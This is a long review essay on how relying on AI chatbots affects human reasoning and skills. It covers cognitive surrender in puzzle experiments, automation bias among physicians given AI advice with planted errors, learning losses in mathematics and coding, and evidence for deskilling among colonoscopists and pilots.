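People given payment and feedback did so much better alone that the chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them. They solved 63% of puzzles with it and 64% without it. The thresholds for the third experiment are rough because each person did only one puzzle alone, and either could be nearly 20 points too high or too low. The direction still makes sense, because people who are better at a task have less to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice.

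In the first experiment, right advice prevented just under half of the errors people would have made alone, and wrong advice led people to get wrong just under a third of the questions they would have answered correctly. Suppose the same proportions held for a task that people do correctly 90% of the time. Right advice would then raise accuracy by less than 5 percentage points and wrong advice would lower it by 28, so the chatbot would need to be right about 86% of the time to avoid reducing accuracy overall. A skilled person would therefore need a much more accurate chatbot than a novice would before she could safely stop checking its advice.

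Average accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally bad. With the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time raises accuracy by 23 points, but all the harm falls on the 5% of cases where it is wrong. If a mistake in those cases does more than about 32 times as much harm as a mistake in the others, people are worse off with the chatbot, even though they are right more often. Such ratios are plausible in medicine, where a chatbot might correctly identify a hundred strained chest muscles and miss a heart attack.

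The user also couldn't judge from her own confidence whether the advice was right. In the third experiment, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. Surrendering to the AI's advice can therefore be a good policy on average and still be dangerous for someone who can't recognise when it is wrong.

### A third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave present their experiments as evidence for what they call Tri-System Theory. It extends dual-process theory, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They add System 3, automated reasoning outside the brain that draws on data and responds to its user. The theory describes several routes from a question to an answer. In offloading, a person thinks about the question, consults the AI system and goes on thinking. In surrender,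 she barely considers the question before adopting the system's answer. In "autopilot", she adopts the answer without considering the question at all. An AI answer can also lead to more deliberation, for example when it contradicts what she expected.

The theory is useful because it separates kinds of AI use that a count of chatbot users would lump together. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI in mathematics, used the distinction between surrender and offloading to explain why chatbots might affect learning in ways that calculators did not. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from Claude, called an update of dual-process theory long overdue.

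It is less clear that a chatbot should count as another system of thinking alongside intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2). Psychologists already disagreed about whether those two are separate systems, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that both rest on common principles. Systems 1 and 2 also describe how one mind produces an answer, whereas a chatbot is a source of advice. Researchers have long studied how people weigh advice from other people without treating the adviser as an extra system in the listener's mind. A simpler explanation of the results is that people use a rule of thumb, such as "the computer is usually right", which would be ordinary System 1 thinking.

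Shaw and Nave designed their feedback experiment partly to distinguish these explanations. If people defer because they think the chatbot is accurate, showing them its errors should make them defer less. Participants did defer less, rejecting wrong advice twice as often, which fits this simpler explanation fairly well. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but seven puzzles may be too few to unlearn a habit. One result does suggest that people treat AI advice differently from human advice. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants went along with language models 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The difference could reflect better arguments as well as greater trust. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave consider System 3 as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Their experiments provide much stronger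 evidence that people defer to chatbots than they do for that claim.

### Doctors and planted errors

Professionals might check more carefully, because they know the subject and are responsible for the outcome. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

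Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether an unreliable chatbot is worse than none. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

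Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would accept in a tool they use.

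Trials in which researchers add no errors to the AI system's output find much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, or 0.6%, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 are about one in ten of the model's errors, so the pathologists seem to have resisted most of them, but harm was rare mainly because the model made few errors.

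*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a less favourable balance when pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 AI-supported assessments, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

Evidence from real consultations is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments and could not distinguish their notes from those of physicians who had no chatbot. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but comparing notes could easily miss the cases that matter most, in which a physician occasionally accepted an error.

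Trials that plant errors in half the cases measure how often doctors catch a mistake, while trials that leave the model's answers unaltered measure whether doctors do better overall. In a trial with 70 clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared asking the AI first with asking it for a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis relative to conventional resources, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). So a doctor can be poor at catching a model's errors and still diagnose better with it, for the same reason as the puzzle solvers, if the errors are rare and do not occur in the most dangerous cases.

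### Explanations and warnings

Making AI systems explain themselves, so that users have something to check, has had disappointing results. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%. *AI Consilium* adds that visual explanations did not remove the harm.

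Citations could work better, since a doctor can read the source and check whether it supports the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone. They then showed the physicians an answer from the model Llama-4 Scout, with passages from the sources it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

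Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the model's citations looked convincing. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A cited passage can make a wrong answer look verified if it discusses the right disease or drug, even when it doesn't settle the question. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

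A warning about a specific answer looks more promising. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating colour-coded from green to red. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

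The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also gave physicians the averaged judgements of three other language models, so some of the improvement may have come from better information about which answers were wrong rather than from closer reading. The physicians may still have been deferring, but to four models instead of one. The light would also give no warning if the other three models made the same mistake as the first.

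## Do people reason less well alone after being helped by AI?

In the experiments on cognitive surrender, people could usually use a chatbot while they answered. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do alone after the chatbot was taken away. Its three online experiments randomly assigned 1,222 adults in the United States to work with or without GPT-5.

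### Fractions, then no chatbot

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3 and, later, (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get a correct reply just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same three final problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

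The second experiment repeated the first with changes to the design. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. GPT-5 was available for the first five questions, and participants then answered three alone.

| Final three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
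| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment probably overstates the effect of AI help. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The exclusions alone could account for the whole gap under the extreme assumption that everyone removed would have solved none of the final problems. Including them would then give average scores of about 54% for the control group and 55% for the AI group.

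For the second experiment, the researchers tested 667 people on three easy fractions before anyone had access to AI, and kept those who solved at least one. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared when the chatbot did, so both groups lost something. This time the exclusions removed about 12% of each group. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.36), and the difference in skipping was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best estimate for fractions. The reading experiment also had a fair test at the start, but only 168 people remained after exclusions.

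### Practice, persistence and capacity

These results could support three claims that are easily confused. People who get help may practise less and so end up less skilled at that task. They may also give up sooner on hard problems. Or they may lose some of their general capacity to think, such as their working memory or ability to concentrate.

A session of about 15 minutes provides almost no evidence about people's capacity to reason, and a difference in practice is a more likely explanation. By the time the sidebar disappeared, people in the control group had done a dozen fraction problems themselves and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Many people in the AI group had done far fewer themselves.

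The evidence on persistence is more mixed. Skipping rose clearly in the first experiment, where the groups were not comparable, and in the small reading experiment, but not in the second experiment. In all three, extra skipping could explain only about half of the gap in solved problems, because people in the AI group also gave more wrong answers. Everyone earned the same flat fee, so participants who skipped problems finished sooner for the same pay. People might persist longer when an answer matters to them.

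Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out that they could have solved it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither.

After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked for answers, 61% of the group, solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The 12% who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%. The people who had asked for answers also skipped problems most often.

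Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that answers do damage and hints do not. The non-users scored 12 points higher than the control group even though both groups had worked unaided, so the AI can hardly have caused the difference. People who ignore a chatbot that could give them answers are probably better at fractions, or more conscientious, than average, even though the short test at the start showed no significant difference between the groups. Similar differences between people could explain part of the 12-point deficit among those who asked for answers.

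The randomised comparison gives a rough check. The AI group as a whole scored 6 points lower than the control group. If the AI affected only the people who asked it for answers, it lowered their scores by about 10 points on average, or by about 7 points if it affected everyone who used the chatbot equally.

### People who are still learning

Most of Liu and colleagues' participants had presumably learned fractions years earlier. Relying on AI may do more harm to someone learning a subject for the first time, because effort is part of how a skill forms. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classes people as learners subject by subject, so an experienced programmer counts as a learner when she starts using an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code).

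In the best-known trial with learners, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practise mathematics, some with unrestricted access to GPT-4. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) quotes an interview in which one of the researchers, Alp Sungu, gave the main results. Those with access scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took alone. These are relative differences, not percentage points.

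A third group used a version of the chatbot that probed what students knew and helped them fill the gaps instead of supplying answers. According to Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, these students did no worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI. They also did no better, despite having more help. The comparison between the two versions of the chatbot was part of the trial's design, unlike the comparison between answers and hints in the fractions experiment, so it is much better evidence that the form of help matters.

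The pattern is similar when people learn facts. Melumad and Yun (2025) asked people to learn about a topic through either a web search or an AI summary, then write advice for a friend unaided. The people who had used AI spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less original advice, which readers found less helpful. Dolan adds that this happened even when the researchers gave both groups identical facts. The difference probably arose because the searchers had to combine what they found across several links, while the AI users received a finished summary.

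Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant. All then took a 14-question quiz on subjects such as finding errors and reading code (DevClass, 2026).

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. That gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the other group's score, though news reports often say that the AI group scored "17% lower". The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill developers most need to check AI-written code. The developers with AI finished around two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result runs against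 its commercial interest.

How much the developers learned again varied with how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports scores of 65% or higher among those who asked it conceptual questions and below 40% among those who had it write the code. The first group did about as well as the average developer who coded by hand. But only 26 people had the assistant, so only a handful used it in each way. They too chose how to use it, and those who asked for finished code may have been the ones who were already struggling.

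### Understanding code one has just produced

A developer may also need to understand the particular program she has made, even if she never needs the underlying skill again. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this understanding in 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot running Qwen3-32B. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and, without advance warning, asked the participant to find them.

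| Program | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood the programs they had made with the chatbot less well than those they had written themselves, but considerably better than a stranger's. Writing prompts and fitting the replies together evidently taught them something. The search for errors tested memory as well as understanding. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs and 34% of those they found in the programs made with the chatbot. The difference between the two kinds of program was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

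The chatbot cut the average writing time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, and added half a minute to the search afterwards. The more serious problem was that the share of errors missed rose from 11.5% to 20%. In a program that handles payroll, one missed error could easily use up the ten minutes saved. The programs were also tiny, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task. Ten admitted to checking the chatbot's code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done" and left the rest to "my future self".

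Other studies of programmers disagree about how large the problem is. Oertel and colleagues cite two experiments. One, by Alakmeh and co-authors with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. In the other, by Balepur and co-authors with 54 students, those who built a website using a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Agents take over more of the work than chatbots do, so if the second result holds up, experiments with chatbots will understate what developers who use agents fail to learn.

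### Help that improves later work

People do not always perform worse alone after being helped by AI. *The "Cognitive Offloading" Paradox* (Hardman) cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies by Xu and co-authors (2026), which found an average effect on learners' performance of 0.75 standard deviations with the AI's help and 0.37 when they worked independently. About half of the apparent benefit therefore remained without the AI. The effects probably differ widely between tools, since a program that quizzes students and one that does their homework may both count as AI support.

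Some of the help that improves learning also reduces effort. Cash and colleagues cite a preprint by Lira and co-authors (2025) in which people became better writers after seeing AI-written examples, although they worked less hard. They also cite preliminary evidence that feedback from an AI collaborator can improve later unaided work. These results don't fit well with the view that learning comes from struggle. A learner who studies a good example can learn something that an hour of unguided effort would not teach.

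Wang and Zhang (2026) surveyed 912 students in China, Europe and the United States, expecting those who offloaded more work to AI to learn less. Instead, these students reported more "transformative learning", meaning that they had questioned old assumptions and changed how they understood their subjects. Students who offloaded a moderate amount reported less than those at either extreme. Hardman takes this to mean that people should hand over large parts of a task or nothing at all, and that the studies showing harm mostly measured scattered, half-hearted use.

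That explanation does not fit the experiments. In the fractions study, the people who did worst had typically handed whole problems over to the AI, and the developers who learned least had handed over the coding. Wang and Zhang also asked students how much they felt they had learned instead of testing them. People who have just read a fluent AI summary may overrate their understanding, so this kind of survey cannot outweigh exam results.

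"Offloading" covers very different kinds of behaviour, and researchers can easily misjudge it from the finished work. Kontorovich and Wallach (2026), in *What the submission does not show*, collected 429 prompts from 23 first-year students who used language models for linear algebra homework. One student, Hanna, submitted a proof that was nearly identical to the model's. Her chat, which a marker would not have seen, showed that she had first asked about an unfamiliar term, noticed another she didn't understand, and proposed a conjecture for the model to check.

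Ten of the 15 students who completed all three assignments changed their main way of using the model between assignments. The same student may ask for answers on one task and explanations on the next, so it would be a mistake to sort students into two types on this basis.

Whether people expect to need the information later may also matter. In three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), each with 172 people, offloading information improved performance on the task but weakened memory of the material in a surprise test. The loss almost vanished when people had to offload but knew about the test in advance. They could evidently use the tool and still learn when they had a reason to, but most people using a chatbot at work have no test to prepare for.

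### Do basic abilities decline?

The evidence that AI weakens thinking itself is much weaker than the evidence about skills. Its most famous source is an MIT experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls a landmark. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Activity in different parts of the brain was less connected the more outside support people had. After the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. In a last session, the ChatGPT users wrote without it and still seemed less engaged.

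This evidence deserves little weight. Brain connectivity during a task indicates how hard or in what way someone is working, not what they can do. If ChatGPT writes most of an essay, we would expect the person to show less brain activity and remember the wording poorly. Only the last session provides evidence about what happens afterwards, and only 18 people took part in it. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and Margondai and colleagues note that Kohrs and co-authors (2026) have since published a comment documenting problems with its analysis and reporting.

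Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and interviewed some of them. Those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking, especially the young, and a statistical analysis linked the difference to cognitive offloading. This sample is much larger, but the survey measured people at a single point in time, and they had chosen how much AI to use. People who find critical thinking hard have more reason to ask for help, so weaker critical thinking may lead to more AI use rather than result from it. *Borrowed or kept?* cites research consistent with this, in which students with a weaker disposition towards critical thinking turned to AI more readily. The offloading analysis can't settle the direction of causation, because it depends on an assumption about whether AI use or critical thinking comes first.

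Earlier technologies give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, including problem-solving. They also cite Benge and Scullin (2025), who pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. These results support the idea that using technology helps preserve the mind, called "technological reserve", more than they support fears of "digital dementia".

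Neither finding transfers easily to chatbots, which can take over much more of the reasoning than a calculator does. The Turkish trial tested an unrestricted chatbot in the same school subject and found the opposite effect. Benge and Scullin's result is a correlation and, like Gerlich's, could reflect reverse causation. People whose memory is starting to fail may give up their computers, which would make technology look protective. Older adults also learned to read, write and argue long before they had these tools, so their experience is weak evidence about children who grow up with them.

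Satellite navigation is a less comforting precedent. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that habitual users had worse spatial memory, and that it declined more steeply over three years. People with a poor sense of direction probably use navigation more, which could explain the worse memory but less easily the steeper decline. Even so, the loss was in finding one's way, which is the skill people had delegated.

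The best argument that using AI won't weaken basic abilities comes from research on cognitive training. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, which people learn through practice, from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention, on which many skills depend. Someone might forget how to do long division but keep the working memory it requires. Psychologists have spent years trying to improve basic abilities with exercises, but people generally get better at the exercises and not at thinking in general. Cash and colleagues reason that if deliberate training barely changes these abilities, handing some tasks to AI probably won't change them much either.

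This is an inference from the effects of short-term training to the effects of long-term disuse, and nobody has tested it directly. An ability that is hard to raise in a few weeks might still decline over decades of disuse, just as adults can do little to grow taller but can lose height with age. Cash and colleagues also acknowledge that schooling is an exception, since it appears to produce modest gains in basic abilities. Years of intensive mental work may therefore do what short courses of exercises do not. If so, children who hand much of their schoolwork to AI could miss part of that gain.

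### How long do the losses last?

Most experiments lasted a day or less. Even before chatbots, the review *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* observed that research on offloading covered only hours or days, and that its effects over a lifetime were unknown. Two of the studies of AI followed people for longer. Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned undergraduates to prepare a presentation with or without a chatbot and tested them 45 days later. Those who had used the chatbot remembered significantly less. Jošt and co-authors (2024) followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks as they learned React, a tool for building websites. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that students who relied more on AI had acquired less skill, though this may be because struggling students relied on it more.

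| Study | What it bears on | Period | Did chance decide who used AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Practice; persistence, less firmly | About 15 minutes, tested at once | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice | Practice problems, then a later exam | Yes |
| Shen and Tamkin | Practice | One session | Yes |
| Oertel and colleagues | Knowledge of one's own code, through less practice with it | One session | Yes, for each program |
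| Barcaui | Knowledge, through less practice | 45 days | Yes |
| Jošt and co-authors | Practice | Ten weeks | No, for how much students relied on it |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Effort during the task; capacity only by inference | Several sessions | Yes, but few stayed to the end |
| Gerlich | Critical thinking, cause unknown | One survey | No |
| Benge and Scullin | Capacity, in favour of technology in general | Varies across 57 studies | No |

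The randomised studies agree fairly well on the effects of practising with AI, but no comparable evidence shows that weeks of AI use make people less persistent in general or reduce their capacity to think. Barcaui's result suggests that some losses outlast the session, but his students lacked knowledge they had never properly acquired. This differs from deskilling, the loss of a skill a person already had. The main evidence for deskilling comes from trained professionals.

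Even the losses in skill might be easy to reverse. A person who scored worse on three fraction problems after using GPT-5 may need to practise only a few more to catch up, or she may have acquired a habit of giving up that will also affect her work on other tasks. Liu and colleagues could have distinguished these possibilities by letting the AI group practise alone for another ten minutes and then testing both groups again a week later.

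## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already have?

Researchers can show that someone has lost a skill only if they know how well that person did the job before AI was introduced. Few workplaces keep good enough records, but colonoscopy clinics often do. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four such clinics in Poland.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so clinics use the rate to judge their doctors' performance. The rate also depends on the patients, because men and older people are more likely to have adenomas.

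In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor works. Because the clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI with those from the AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

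The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

A before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. With so many more patients, doctors may have hurried, but the clinics' data did not include withdrawal times (how long a doctor inspects the bowel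 while drawing the camera out), which could have shown whether they did. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were slightly younger, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for over a third of all patients.

The results with AI make the deskilling explanation harder to accept. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies when they used AI, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group already performed worse unaided after using it. It seems at least as likely that the extra workload or the different patients lowered detection both with and without AI.

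The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The rate at the clinic that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points. A clinic or doctor with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a more ordinary rate in the next, even if nothing has changed. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

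Several doctors and researchers, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), wrote to the journal about the study. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials. That description is fair, and much more cautious than most of the news coverage.

### What later studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure needs no laboratory test, but it ignores smaller polyps and relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

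| Doctors | Measure | Unassisted, before AI | With AI | Unassisted, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unassisted performance clearly changed. The less experienced doctors appeared to improve mostly because three of those with lower detection rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss. AI had not helped these doctors to begin with. They may have paid little attention to it, in which case they had no reason to lose skill.

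The Polish study also tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Polish study, suggest that any loss may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, it was probably a lapse in attention. A doctor with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but she may get used to waiting for the software to mark one. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and co-authors in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Inattention can harm a patient as much as lost skill can, but it should be much easier to reverse.

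*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and co-authors, found no decline over a longer period at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving and the others stayed about the same. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. The matching was also imperfect. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and 16 in the equally large group examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributed this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the groups. He added that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy varied too much to support a definite conclusion.

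There is even less evidence from other specialties. For *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026, and the only evidence of lost unassisted skill he reported was the Polish study. He chose his sources selectively and could have missed others. Still, no comparable before-and-after study of radiologists or pathologists seems to have appeared. Researchers have asked doctors what they expect to happen. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians who work with heart tracings feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" if software supplied the diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about the same risk. Doctors may be right to worry, but surveys of their expectations can't show whether they have lost skill.

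### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airlines automated much of the cockpit decades before hospitals bought AI, and their experience suggests some parts of a skill last longer than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and co-authors tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Margondai and colleagues regard this pattern as the best guide to what AI may do to professional skill.

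Casner's study is an imperfect guide because it did not test the same pilots before they had worked with automation, so some of the weaker skills may never have been strong. Manual skills can also suffer. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had made pilots worse at flying by hand.

Still, there are good reasons to expect thinking skills to fade sooner than hand-flying skills. Pilots normally take off and land by hand even in a highly automated aircraft, so they keep some practice at controlling it, but they get almost no practice at working out their position because a map display shows it throughout every flight. Losing track of position is also harder to notice than a handling mistake. If a pilot pulls too hard on the controls, the aircraft responds at once and she corrects it, but nothing feels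 wrong when she loses track of where she is. Automation also gives her mind more opportunity to wander.

The Polish colonoscopies fit this pattern, if the decline was real. Doctors still reached the far end of the bowel in about 99% of unassisted examinations after AI arrived, so there is no sign that they had become worse at steering the camera, which the software had never done for them. The decline was in noticing growths, which the software had helped them do. By contrast, when an analyst asks a language model to assess a company, the work she hands over is nearly all thinking, and typing the request doesn't keep her in practice.

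Regulators focused first on manual flying. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors. Its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path also covers monitoring the aircraft and managing the automation. Casner's results suggest that this broader advice was needed, because a pilot who flies by hand along a route drawn on the map display is practising aircraft handling, the part of her skill that was most likely to last anyway.

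### Asking office workers about their thinking

Studies of office workers have mostly asked people about their thinking instead of testing it. In 2025, Lee and co-authors at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers. For each example, they asked about the workers' critical thinking and their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking on the task. Fortune (2025) described the result less precisely, reporting that leaning too heavily on tools such as ChatGPT was associated with weaker critical thinking.

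That finding is weak evidence of what the workers could do without AI. Someone who lets a chatbot draft a routine email may think less about the email and remain just as able to write one. Useful tools are meant to reduce effort, and it is sensible to check a reliable tool less closely than an unreliable one, so the result could reflect good judgement, carelessness or both. People can also misjudge their own work with AI. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

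In a larger study, published in April 2026, Sarah Baldeo examined confidence among 1,923 working adults in the United States and Canada, who used AI as they normally would on ten simulated work tasks. According to Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking*, those who relied heavily on AI were more likely to feel that it was "doing the thinking" for them, and they had less confidence in their own reasoning. People who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions were more confident and felt more strongly that the ideas were theirs. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) quotes Baldeo as concluding that the problem was "the degree of passive acceptance", not AI use itself.

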